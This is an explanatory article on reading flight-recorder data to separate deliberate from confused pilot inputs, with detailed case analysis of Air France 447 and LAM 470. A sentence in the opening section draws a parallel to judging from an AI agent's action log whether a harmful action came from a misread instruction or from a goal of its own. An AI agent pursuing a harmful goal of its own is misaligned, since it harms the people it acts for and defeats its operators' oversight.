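# Flight-data signatures that separate deliberate from confused pilot inputs

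## What flight recorders show, and what intent means in an accident report

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that keeps a running record of a flight. Large airliners carry two. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores control positions, system states and flight parameters over time, and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech, warnings and other cockpit sounds. After an accident, investigators mostly use them to find out what the aircraft did and what broke. Sometimes there was at most a minor fault, and the aircraft crashed because of a pilot's control inputs. Investigators then have to work out whether the pilot misunderstood the situation or meant to crash.

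Three accidents illustrate how much confused and deliberate inputs can differ. On Air France 447 (2009), a pilot held nose-up inputs despite a stall warning until the Airbus A330 hit the Atlantic. On LAM 470 (2013), a Mozambican Embraer 190, someone alone on the flight deck used the autopilot to command a descent into the ground. On Germanwings 9525 (2015), the co-pilot of an Airbus A320 did much the same, after rehearsing the altitude selections on the previous flight. Operators of AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a long series of actions, now face a similar question. They must judge from an action log, a time-ordered record of inputs, tool calls, results and messages, whether a harmful action came from a misread instruction or from a goal.

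### What the recorders store

US rules require newly built airliners to record at least 88 parameters, including altitude, airspeed, heading and attitude, according to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, an overview by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Some recorders track more than 1,000 other items, from flap position to autopilot mode, and the memory holds 25 hours of data. The number of parameters varies widely between aircraft. The Germanwings A320, which dated from 1991, recorded about 600, according to the *Final Report* (2016) on that accident by the BEA, the French accident investigator. The Air France A330 recorded about 1,300, according to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012).

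As Joseph Gregor explains in the NTSB's *Journal of Accident Investigation* (2006), the FDR samples these parameters rather than recording them continuously, and groups the samples into blocks that typically cover one second each. Some parameters appear several times in a block, some once, and a few less often. If a pilot turns a knob and turns it back between two samples, the data won't show it. Any judgment that a pilot's inputs were smooth or jerky should account for these gaps.

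The CVR has four channels, usually including one from each pilot's microphone and one from an area microphone that picks up sounds throughout the cockpit, including engine noise, warnings, seat movements and many clicks. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) limits the transcript to words and sounds, without interpretation, and advises care before attributing a click or a thump to a particular action. On LAM 470, the clicks were informative because they matched a change in the FDR data. Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014), found them consistent with someone rolling the altitude selector as the recorded altitude setting changed.

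Voice recorders also cover less time than data recorders. Digital ones commonly hold two hours of audio before overwriting it. In *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018), the NTSB asked the US regulator to require 25-hour recorders, citing investigations that had lacked the relevant audio. The short recording time is especially a problem when intent is in question, because a pilot may prepare well before the act. For Germanwings 9525, the FDR held data from the whole previous flight, but the CVR held audio from only the last 50 minutes of that flight.

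The two recorders keep separate clocks, generally with no time stamps on the data. To line them up, analysts look for events that left a mark on both. The usual one is a press of the microphone key: the FDR logs the key as down, and the radio call turns up on the CVR. Gregor automates the search with a cross-correlation,

$$Z(n) = \sum_k \mathrm{FDR}(k)\cdot \mathrm{CVR}(k+n)$$

where each sequence is 1 while the key is down and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of samples by which the analyst shifts one against the other. A product equals 1 only where both sequences have the key down, so Z(n) counts the matches and peaks at the best offset. A radio call that air traffic control also taped then ties both recorders to the time of day.

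The FDR samples the key once a second, so a single press fixes the offset between the recorders only to within about a second. Alarms can allow a closer alignment. On Air France 447 there were so many, especially stall warnings, that the BEA aligned the recorders to roughly 100 milliseconds. That precision matters when judging whether a pilot reacted to a warning, because an input that began half a second before the alarm was not a response to it.

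### What the recorders leave out

The flight recorders on these three aircraft stored sound and data but no pictures. The FDR records the position of a control, not of the pilot's hand, so its data cannot distinguish a firm pull from a tense arm or show where the other hand was resting.

Investigators can tell from the data which pilot made an input for only some controls. On an Airbus, each pilot has a sidestick, a hand controller for pitch and roll, and the FDR records the two separately. Both pilots can reach the knob that sets the autopilot's altitude, and the FDR records the new altitude but not which pilot selected it.

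The record of what a pilot could see has gaps too. Air France 447's FDR normally recorded the airspeed shown on the left-hand display, but the pilot flying (the one handling the controls) sat on the right. The BEA had to reconstruct his display from other evidence, including fault messages in the memory of two flight computers. A parameter can also mean something different from what its name suggests. The A330 recorded whether the flight director bars, which guide a pilot's pitch and roll, were visible on the displays, but not whether anyone pressed the buttons that switch them on and off. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times. The BEA concluded that nobody had pressed the buttons, but its only evidence was that the changes on the two sides were almost simultaneous.

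And a perfect copy of the display would still leave open whether the pilot looked at it, and what he made of it.

### A few flying terms

A **stall** is a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It is not an engine failure, and it can happen with the nose up and the engines at high power. Recovery requires lowering the nose, which is unnatural in an aircraft that is already falling. Pulling back may feel like the way to stop the fall, but it keeps the stall going.

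The **selected altitude** is the target height that a pilot dials into the autopilot. The aircraft flies to it only in certain **autopilot modes**. A mode is the rule the autopilot is following, such as holding a height or descending to the selected one. According to the BEA, an A320 pilot who wants an "open descent" selects an altitude below the current one and then pulls the knob. The autopilot then pitches the aircraft to reach and hold a target speed. If the pilot turns the knob in level cruise without pulling it, the number on the panel changes but the aircraft stays at the same altitude.

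The **autothrottle**, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust automatically. In an open descent it commands idle, so idle engines alone are not evidence that anyone pulled the levers back.

A **ground proximity warning** is an automatic alert that the aircraft is getting dangerously close to terrain. It tends to come late in a descent. According to the Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations' timeline, the first alert on LAM 470 came at 2,010 feet above the ground, 25 seconds before the recording ended.

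### Five questions, in order

An investigator who suspects a deliberate act has five things to establish, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. What moved?
2. Did a person move it, or did the aircraft?
3. Which person?
4. What did that person believe was happening?
5. What result did that person want?

Flight recorders are best at showing what moved and whether a person moved it. Some parameters show both. On LAM 470, the FDR tracked the handle position for the speed brakes, panels that rise from the wing to slow an aircraft or steepen its descent, so the Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations could conclude that someone had opened them by hand. Other cases require inference. The autothrottle could have disengaged because it failed or because someone pressed a button. A failure would have displayed a caution message, which the FDR would have recorded. It recorded none, so the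 investigators inferred that someone had disengaged the autothrottle manually. Test pilots then replayed the last 12 minutes in a full-motion simulator, which behaved very much as the aircraft had.

Investigators usually identify who made the inputs by ruling out the other people on board. On Germanwings 9525, the CVR recorded the captain saying he was leaving, then the cockpit door opening and closing. It also recorded one person breathing, on both pilots' tracks. The BEA attributed the breathing to the co-pilot because it continued while the captain was talking and disappeared while the co-pilot was eating. It remained audible until seven seconds before impact. This indicates that the co-pilot was alive in the cockpit for almost the whole descent, and makes it less likely, though not impossible, that he had collapsed.

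No flight-data parameter records what a pilot believed or wanted. The closest evidence is speech. Two puzzled pilots will often talk about their confusion, and their words are fairly good evidence of what they thought. A pilot alone in a cockpit has nobody to talk to, so his silence is much weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Acts on purpose, results not

When reading flight-recorder data, it is more useful to ask whether the pilot intended the result than whether he intended the input, because the input is nearly always intentional. A confused pilot usually pulls the stick because he wants the nose up, and he wants the nose up because he misunderstands what the aircraft is doing. The exception is a slip, where he reaches for one control and moves another. Slips aside, confused and deliberate pilots both intend to move the control, and probably intend the aircraft's immediate response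 as well, but only the deliberate pilot intends the crash.

Accident reports may describe either a single action or a whole crash as intentional. The Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations writes that someone "intentionally deactivated" part of the air supply on LAM 470. It bases this on the absence of a caution message. Here "intentionally" means by hand rather than through a fault, which leaves the person's purpose open. The BEA goes much further on Germanwings 9525, classifying the crash itself as "Deliberate flight into terrain".

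### Three signatures and how to weigh them

Flight data can't directly show what a pilot wanted, so any argument that the pilot wanted the result must rest on signatures. A signature is a pattern in recorded data that is more likely under one explanation of an act than under another. Three signatures come up repeatedly.

**Persistence** means continuing an action after a warning, refusal or correction. It can suggest intent, because a mistaken person would be expected to stop when corrected. But a mistaken pilot may also continue if he doesn't hear the warning or doesn't believe it.

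A **preparatory act** is a step that does no harm itself but makes a later harmful step possible or harder to stop. Locking the cockpit door can be one, though pilots also have ordinary reasons to lock it. Most such steps have innocent uses, so interpreting one depends largely on its timing and on whether the innocent use fits the circumstances.

The remaining signature is whether the control inputs are **smooth or erratic**. Smooth inputs are few and steady and lead toward one target, while erratic ones are frequent, large or self-reversing. Smooth inputs might suggest a plan and erratic ones confusion, but only if the pilot made them by hand, because an autopilot flies smoothly regardless of who programmed it or why.

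To compare signatures it helps to have a measure of strength. The likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if the act was deliberate, divided by how probable it is if the person was confused:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{confused})}$$

A ratio above 1 favours a deliberate act, and a ratio below 1 favours confusion. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence does little to distinguish between them, however dramatic it looks.

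A shopper walks out of a shop with an unpaid coat over one arm. The manager learns almost nothing from seeing the shopper pass the till, since thieves and absent-minded people both do that, and the ratio of the two rates is about 1. Cutting off the security tag in the fitting room is much stronger evidence. If 30 in 100 thieves do it, and 1 in 1,000 absent-minded shoppers (the numbers are invented), the ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.001, or 300. To work out how likely theft is, the manager also needs the starting odds. If 50 people forget to pay for every one who steals, the odds after seeing the cut tag are 300 × 1/50, or 6 to 1 in favour of theft.

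Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given each explanation. A pilot who ignores both the radio and a knock on the door may be doing so for one reason, and counting these as two separate signs exaggerates the case. The ratio also compares only the explanations put into it. A pilot who has lost consciousness does not respond to anything, and the fraction above leaves out that possibility.

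Deliberate airliner crashes are too rare for anyone to calculate the fraction from observed frequencies. It is mainly useful as a reminder that anyone who cites a trace as a sign of intent should estimate, even roughly, how often a confused pilot would produce the same trace.

### Why the reports are worded as they are

The reports used here come from safety investigations. The rules for these investigations are in Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Paragraph 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The 13th edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) keeps that objective.

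The no-blame rule does not forbid a finding about intent. The BEA prints the no-blame statement near the front of its Germanwings report and a few pages later writes that the co-pilot "intentionally modified the autopilot settings". Intent can be part of the cause, and investigators need to know the cause to prevent a repetition. The rule restricts how they use the finding. The BEA's eleven recommendations address issues such as medical evaluation of pilots, loss-of-licence insurance and the limits of medical confidentiality.

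This also shows in the reports' wording. For Air France 447, the BEA lists a succession of events that includes "Inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Here the BEA is judging the inputs against what the situation required, not judging the person. The final report on LAM 470 is more guarded. Its statement of probable cause, as given in Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ 190-100 IGW (ERJ-190AR) C9-EMC, Friday 29 November 2013*, attributes the descent to inputs by "the person believed to be the Captain" and does not mention a motive. The absence of the word "deliberate" from such a report's statement of cause is therefore only weak evidence against intent.

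Suspicion of a crime can also change who holds the evidence. After reading out the Germanwings CVR, the BEA thought unlawful interference (aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage) was probably involved. European law then required it to pass the relevant material to the judicial authorities at once, but allowed it to continue its own investigation, which it did. But when ICAO amended Annex 13 on 27 March 2026, it acknowledged that some investigations had ended early or moved entirely to other organisations, with final reports delayed or never issued. It tied the change to recent accidents involving suspected unlawful interference. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028. Until then at least, a thin or missing report on a suspected deliberate crash may result more from who took over the case than from the strength of the recorder evidence.

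## Air France 447: nose-up inputs against a stall warning

Search teams recovered both of Air France 447's recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, 23 months after the crash of 1 June 2009, and the BEA read out all the flight data and two hours of cockpit sound. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were stalling, although the pilot flying's inputs, viewed alone, look like clear persistence against a warning. He pulled the A330 into a climb that it could not sustain and kept the nose high through 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. When his colleague took the controls, he took them back almost at once.

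### The last 4 minutes and 23 seconds

The captain left for his rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours. The co-pilot in the left seat had 6,547, and more than five times as much experience on this aircraft type. The pilot flying was uneasy about the storm belt ahead and wanted to climb, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. At 2:06 he warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence and promised to call them when it was over.

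At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight-control computers rejected the speeds and switched to "alternate law", a mode in which they no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right, and he fought the roll with sideways inputs nearly from stop to stop. He also pulled back, and within ten seconds the nose had risen from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second.

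The left-seat co-pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds", then began reading out failure messages in no clear order. When he noticed from the instruments that they were climbing, he asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying made several nose-down inputs, and by 2:10:49 the pitch was down to a little above 6 degrees and the roll was under control. But he never lowered the nose enough to stop the climb, which had peaked at about 7,000 feet a minute and had already slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots.

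At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, and this time it continued. The pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled back. Two seconds later the aircraft began to shake, probably because of buffet, the vibration from disturbed airflow as a wing nears the stall. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that trims the aircraft in pitch, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up over about a minute and stayed there until impact.

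At about 2:11:37 the pilot flying said "I don't have control of the plane at all". The left-seat co-pilot called "controls to the left", took priority, which disables the other sidestick, and twice moved his own sidestick to the left stop. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately, without announcing it.

The captain returned at 2:11:42, and a few seconds later the stall warning stopped, although nothing had improved. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute. Its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) had passed 40 degrees. For about 30 seconds the pilot flying held his stick at the left stop and nose-up. At 2:12:02 he said "I have no more displays", and his colleague said "we have no valid indications". About 15 seconds later he lowered the nose, and the stall warning came back.

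At about 2:13:47 both pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time, and the pilot flying said "go ahead you have the controls". The ground proximity warnings began at 2:14:17, first "sink rate" and then "pull up". The recording ended at 2:14:28, with the nose 16 degrees up. Pulling up is the wrong response to a stall, but nose-up inputs in those last eleven seconds are not evidence of intent because the pilots could have been following the "pull up" warning.

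The pilot's inputs almost certainly caused the climb. The BEA simulated the aircraft's behaviour up to 2:10:54, the limit of the aerodynamic model, and found that without those inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with only slight changes in pitch and altitude. Turbulence did not raise the nose, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout the flight.

### How lowering the nose brought the warning back

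The stall warning on the A330 depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack, and they need a reasonable flow of air to work. That requirement led to some perverse feedback on this flight:

1. To avoid false alarms, the aircraft's systems treat all the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Without a valid reading, there is no stall warning.
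2. With the nose held high, the angle of attack went above 40 degrees. The air was now meeting the probes from well below, and the measured speeds fell under 60 knots. The warning stopped, although the aircraft was in a deeper stall than before.
3. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speeds rose. At least one reading became valid again, and the warning restarted.
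4. When he raised the nose, the measured speeds dropped and the warning stopped.

Correctly lowering the nose could therefore set off the stall warning, and wrongly raising it could stop the warning. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. The BEA found that on at least two of those occasions the pilot flying appears to have reacted with a nose-up input, which stopped it. The control inputs alone do not show that he was undoing each recovery on purpose, because a pilot who trusted the warning and did not know about the 60-knot rule could have done the same. The BEA does not claim that he noticed the connection between his inputs and the warning, and whether he did is a guess.

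This explanation also applies only from about 2:11:45, when the feedback became perverse. By then, in the BEA's view, it was doubtless already too late to recover. The warning had been continuous and correct for the preceding 54 seconds.

The stall warning was also distorted at the start, though less severely. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. With all three probes iced up, the computed Mach number was far too low, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. The BEA calculated that the warning should have lasted until about 2:10:15.5 and then sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. Instead, the pilots got two fragments. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold, so ordinary turbulence can trigger a brief warning, which a crew may reasonably think is spurious. Hearing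 these fragments first may have led the pilots to distrust the warning later.

### Startle explains the first pull better than the rest

The BEA formed a human-factors group to interpret the crew's behaviour. It included pilots from the European and French aviation authorities, a cognitive scientist, a doctor and BEA investigators. The group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way, which is close to asking for the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

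The group attributes the first nose-up input to startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden and unexpected event. Startle can make a pilot's first inputs far too large and disrupt his thinking for a while afterwards. The BEA calls the early inputs "abrupt and excessive" and thinks the startle was worse because the crew had no practice in flying by hand at high altitude and the aircraft responded to roll inputs in an unfamiliar way. The pilot flying may also have been trying to regain his cruising altitude, because the iced probes made his display show a false loss of about 330 feet.

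In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them to the stop, and the pitch increased by 8 degrees. Two startled crews on the same type of aircraft made much the same mistake, so it would be odd to treat the Air France pilot's first pull as a sign of intent.

But the TAM crew answered each stall warning by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Those crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, except for some deliberate descents after a stall warning. None of these flights had anything like Air France 447's climb and sustained stall. Comparable flights support startle as an explanation for a few seconds of inputs, but give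 much less support for it as an explanation for four minutes. The BEA likewise finds the first reaction fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence.

Investigators could test two physical explanations for the pilot's persistent nose-up inputs. One was that an awkward sitting position might have made him pull back without meaning to, but the settings on the recovered parts of his seat suited his build. The other was that he tended to pull back whenever he moved the stick sideways, but data from his control check while taxiing in Rio showed no such habit.

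The recorded data cannot establish which of the remaining explanations for the pilot's nose-up inputs is correct. He may have been absorbed by the roll, the speeds or the failure messages. The clear sky just above the cloud layer may have attracted him. Turbulence may have masked the aircraft's response, or he may have had no attention left for pitch. He may also have begun, "more or less consciously", the climb he had wanted before the autopilot disconnected.

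The last of these matters most for the question of intent because, if it is right, he raised the nose on purpose to climb but did not want the aircraft to stall. The BEA says it cannot determine what pitch he was aiming for, and it leaves open whether the nose-up inputs were deliberate. Nothing in the report suggests that he wanted to crash.

### What the crew had practised

The BEA's evidence on training comes from documents and is about as reliable as the flight data. Neither co-pilot had trained in flight at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand. They had practised stalls in simulators, at a simulated altitude of about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared the response. Both had practised for unreliable airspeed in the simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise did not include the many failure messages they received over the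 Atlantic.

The training records show what the pilots had not practised, but linking those gaps to their behaviour takes judgement. It seems likely that practice would have saved them, though the records cannot show this. Air France 447's crew never called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but the BEA found no sign that any crew had carried it out in 13 similar events, so the omission reveals almost nothing about this crew in particular.

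### Did they hear the stall warning?

The CVR clearly recorded the stall warning, but at most one comment about it from the three pilots. After the first fragments of the warning, the left-seat co-pilot asked "What is that?", possibly referring to the alarm. The BEA offers two explanations for the pilots' silence and does not choose between them.

One possible explanation for the nose-up inputs is that the pilots did not register the stall warning. The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to notice an alarm, and that they tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear. The cockpit was already noisy, with an altitude alert sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. There was also no specific visual sign of a stall, because the stall marking had disappeared from the speed displays.

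The other explanation is that the pilot flying heard the warning and misjudged it. He set full thrust as it began, which the BEA regards as a probable reaction to it. He had reduced thrust four seconds earlier, so he may have thought the reduction had caused the warning and tried to reverse it. Full thrust with the nose well up was also close to the stall drill for take-off, which called for a pitch of 12.5 degrees. At 38,000 feet, the engines could not produce enough thrust for that to work. He may also have believed, as many pilots did, that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only in its normal control mode.

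The recordings contain the noise and the thrust changes, but what the pilot noticed or believed is inference. Research on other people can show only that missing an alarm is possible. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the question of intent, because either could make a pilot who wanted to live keep pulling back on the stick.

The BEA compared statements from crews in 17 similar events. The crews had noticed the stall warning but were surprised by it, and many tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation. If ordinary crews so often doubt a brief stall warning, then ignoring one has a likelihood ratio near 1 and does little to separate deliberate from confused inputs. But the BEA says that other crews could well behave the same way only about the first, fragmentary warning. It has no other case of a crew that kept pulling back through 54 seconds of continuous warning,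 so no one can estimate a likelihood ratio for that behavior.

### A fear of flying too fast

Some of the best evidence of what the pilot flying believed suggests he thought the aircraft was going too fast. At 2:10:47 he reduced thrust. Towards the end of the continuous stall warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. Idling the engines, extending the speed brakes and holding the nose up are sensible steps for a pilot who thinks he is going too fast, but all three make a stall worse.

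The BEA identified several things that might have given him this idea. A message on the central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Around the time the warning began, the trend arrow on his speed display probably showed the aircraft accelerating, because the computer had registered the recovery of an iced probe as a sudden gain in speed. His training had also associated buffet with both overspeed and stalling, although the A330 shakes this way only near a stall.

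This explanation is stronger than most of the others because it rests on his own words and on recorded lever movements. But it does not fully account for his selecting full thrust at 2:10:51, which is the opposite of what a pilot worried about overspeed should do, and his remark about speed came some 50 seconds later. The BEA concludes that he was responding to overspeed and stall at once, with actions that worked against each other, which seems right for a pilot who could not tell which problem he had.

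### Rebuilding the flight director bars

The flight director bars may have encouraged him to keep the nose up. The FDR recorded when the bars were visible but not where they were on the display, so the BEA had to calculate their position. The calculation needed the right-hand airspeed, which was only partly known for about the first 40 seconds. The BEA therefore worked with two cases, one with the probe staying frozen for as long as possible and one with it thawing as early as possible. This gave a range of positions for the horizontal bar, though for some seconds it gave only an upper limit.

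When the bars reappeared at 2:10:26, they were in a mode that guides the pilot towards a target vertical speed. The target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate his inputs had already produced. From 2:10:47 it was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. As the continuous stall warning began, the horizontal bar indicated slightly nose-up. The aircraft's pitch then stayed close to the bar, on average a little above it.

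The BEA thinks the flight director bars probably influenced the pilot flying. The bars disappear when the computers cannot calculate valid guidance, so a pilot may well trust them when they return. The conclusion that he was following the bar is a judgement based on a calculated close match between the bar and the aircraft's pitch. He never mentioned the bars or their change of mode.

The flight director bars were absent from 2:10:08 to 2:10:17, while the pilot flying was pulling the nose up to 11 degrees. They were absent again from 2:11:40 to 2:12:52, which includes the half-minute of nose-up stick after the captain's return. At best, the bars help to explain his inputs during the minute or so in between. That minute includes most of the continuous stall warning, when startle is a weak explanation and the perverse feedback had not yet begun.

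### What a deliberate reading would have to explain away

Suppose that someone claimed the pilot flying meant to crash. The record contains a good deal that such a claim would have to account for:

- Ice started the sequence, at a moment that he did not choose. The BEA's account of the preceding two hours contains no preparatory act. A few minutes earlier he had been telling the cabin crew to take care.
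- He made partial corrections. He lowered the nose when his colleague asked him to, from 11 degrees to about 6, and lowered it again after 2:12.
- He said that he was confused. He reported that he had no control and no displays, and asked whether he had really set full thrust.
- The left-seat co-pilot called the captain repeatedly, starting just before the continuous warning. There were five more calls between 2:11:10 and 2:11:27. These are evidence of the caller's state of mind, but the pilot flying did nothing recorded to prevent them, and the captain got in without difficulty.
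- He offered his colleague the controls, about 40 seconds before impact.

The pilot's words alone do not prove that he was confused, because a pilot who wanted to hide his purpose could pretend to be. The corrections are stronger evidence, because they reduced the climb that was leading to the stall. The two are not independent, though, since real confusion would tend to produce both. The stop-to-stop roll inputs are also consistent with a startled pilot, but this does not establish that erratic inputs indicate confusion in general.

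The pilot flying took back sidestick priority at 2:11:37, which counts against the view that he was confused. Someone determined to crash would do that, but so might a frightened pilot who could not bear to let go, and there are no figures for how often that happens. The BEA says it could not explain the act and treats it as a symptom of the breakdown in teamwork. This is a judgement, but his later offer of the controls supports it.

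The pilot's persistence with nose-up inputs is therefore weak evidence of intent. It would be much stronger evidence if there were good reason to think that he had taken in the stall warning, believed it, and known that lowering the nose was the remedy. The record supports none of these, and his remark about speed suggests he thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

### Two verdicts on the airline and the manufacturer

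French courts later had to decide whether failings by Air France and Airbus caused the crash, given the pilots' actions. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found negligence but no provable causal link to the crash, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, the companies' failures led to the pilots' inputs, so the inputs did not break the causal link to the crash.

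The pilots' intent was not at issue in either court. The companies had blamed pilot error, which implies that the crew made a mistake. The appeal judgment goes further than the BEA, which lists the control inputs among the events that led to the crash, but the finding "solely and entirely responsible" concerns legal liability and adds no evidence of what the pilot flying believed.

The conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and Air France said it would appeal too, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The appeals will concern points of law rather than events in the cockpit, as Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) notes.

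## LAM 470: a descent commanded through the autopilot

The autopilot on LAM 470 stayed engaged to the end, unlike on Air France 447, where the pilot was flying by hand with a false airspeed reading. Investigators found no mechanical fault in the aircraft, an Embraer 190 about a year old. Someone commanded the descent through a series of settings, and the interim report by the Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations gives the time of each from the FDR. These times show almost beyond doubt that someone was operating the controls by hand over a period of more than nine minutes. That person's intent is a separate question, and the two settings most relevant to it are a target altitude below the ground and speed brakes that stayed open.

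The flight left Maputo for Luanda on 29 November 2013 with 33 people on board. The pilots spent most of it chatting about politics and social matters, in a conversation the investigators found "cordial, if not pleasant" (quoted in Moores, 2016, *Human tragedy of the LAM Mozambique air crash*). Then the first officer said he had to go to the toilet and asked whether the captain had the controls. The captain answered "no problem". According to FlightGlobal's account of the final report, someone began to turn the altitude selector about 75 seconds after the cockpit door closed.

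### The last ten minutes

All times below are UTC, on the recorder's clock.

| Time | What the FDR recorded | Why investigators attribute it to a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 11:06:36 | Selected altitude changes from 38,000 ft to 4,288 ft | Clicks of the selector on the CVR |
| 11:06:52 | Selected altitude changes to 1,888 ft, then to 592 ft | Clicks of the selector on the CVR |
| 11:07:25 | Flow from air-conditioning pack 2 falls to near zero for 76 seconds | No caution |
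| 11:07:41 | Autothrottle disengages | No caution |
| 11:08:31 | Autopilot leaves altitude hold and enters its descent mode | No sign of a computer failure |
| 11:08:42 | Autothrottle re-engages and moves the thrust levers to idle | Only the re-engagement was manual |
| 11:09:01 | Autothrottle disengages again | No caution |
| 11:09:26 | Thrust levers advance, then return to idle nine seconds later | Autothrottle was off |
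| 11:09:52 | Target speed switches from automatic to manual | The switch is a knob on the panel |
| 11:10:54 | Speed brakes open and stay open | The sensor is on the handle |
| 11:12:52 | Pressure in both bleed-air supplies falls to near zero | No caution |
| 11:13:27 | Master caution comes on for six seconds near 17,000 ft | Unexplained |
| 11:16:01 | Last change of target speed; first ground proximity alert | Speed knob |
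| 11:16:26 | Recording ends | |

The altitude changes did not affect the flight path at first because the autopilot was holding 38,000 feet. The aircraft cruised for almost two minutes with its target altitude far below it. At 11:08:31 someone selected "flight level change", a mode that works much like the Airbus open descent. When the autothrottle came back on eleven seconds later, it pulled the thrust levers to idle, as it normally would. A slip with the altitude knob could not have started the descent, because that took a second command on a different control, which came after a long pause.

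The altitudes look oddly exact. All of them, including 38,000, are multiples of 16, so the recorder probably stored the setting in 16-foot steps. The pilot probably dialled round figures of 4,300, 1,900 and 600 feet. The interim report does not explain the numbers.

### Two times for the impact

Accounts of the crash put the impact at either 11:16:04 or 11:16:26, and the interim report contains both times. The recording ends at the later time. The earlier time appears in the investigators' history of the flight, pieced together from radar, air traffic control transcripts and FDR data. Namibian radar had lost the aircraft 15 seconds before that, at 11:15:49, when it was at 6,600 feet.

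*LAM Mozambique Airlines* (2020), an account of the accident that draws on the final report, attributes the earlier time to the FDR, but that time does not fit the FDR data. The aircraft was still 2,010 feet above the ground at 11:16:01. To hit the ground three seconds later, it would have had to descend at about 40,000 feet a minute, nearly four times its highest recorded rate.

The altitudes also rule out the possibility that the radar clock ran 22 seconds behind the recorder's. With that offset, radar would have recorded the aircraft at 6,600 feet ten seconds after the FDR recorded it at 5,150. If the clocks agreed, the aircraft fell 1,450 feet in the 12 seconds between those two readings, or about 7,250 feet a minute, which is quite plausible for this descent. So 11:16:04 is probably an estimate, and too early a one, of when the aircraft reached the ground after dropping off the radar.

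The difference doesn't affect the order of the inputs, because one clock timed them all, but it can mislead anyone who combines the two sets of times. FlightGlobal's article on the interim report puts the first ground proximity alert 12 seconds after the loss of radar contact and the impact 15 seconds after that loss. That would give the pilot three seconds of warning, but he had 25.

### Inferring a hand from a missing caution

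The investigators inferred that the autothrottle was disconnected manually because a failure would have raised a caution, and the FDR recorded none. This inference, made in the footnotes to the interim report, is sound if every relevant failure produces a caution, if the recorder reliably captures cautions, and if failure and manual disconnection are the only possibilities. The interim report bases the first assumption on the aircraft's design and doesn't say how many kinds of failure the investigators considered. The second has better support. A six-second caution was recorded at 11:13:27, so cautions were being recorded at least by then. SKYbrary's *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013* also reports that the aircraft carried two combined recorders, each storing both sound and flight data, and that their contents were identical. A gap in one recorder's memory is therefore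 unlikely to explain the missing cautions, though a fault upstream would have affected both recorders.

The investigators used a simulator to reproduce the deactivation of pack 2, one of two units that supply conditioned air to the cabin. This improves on the autothrottle argument because it tests whether switching a pack off by hand leaves the trace that the FDR recorded.

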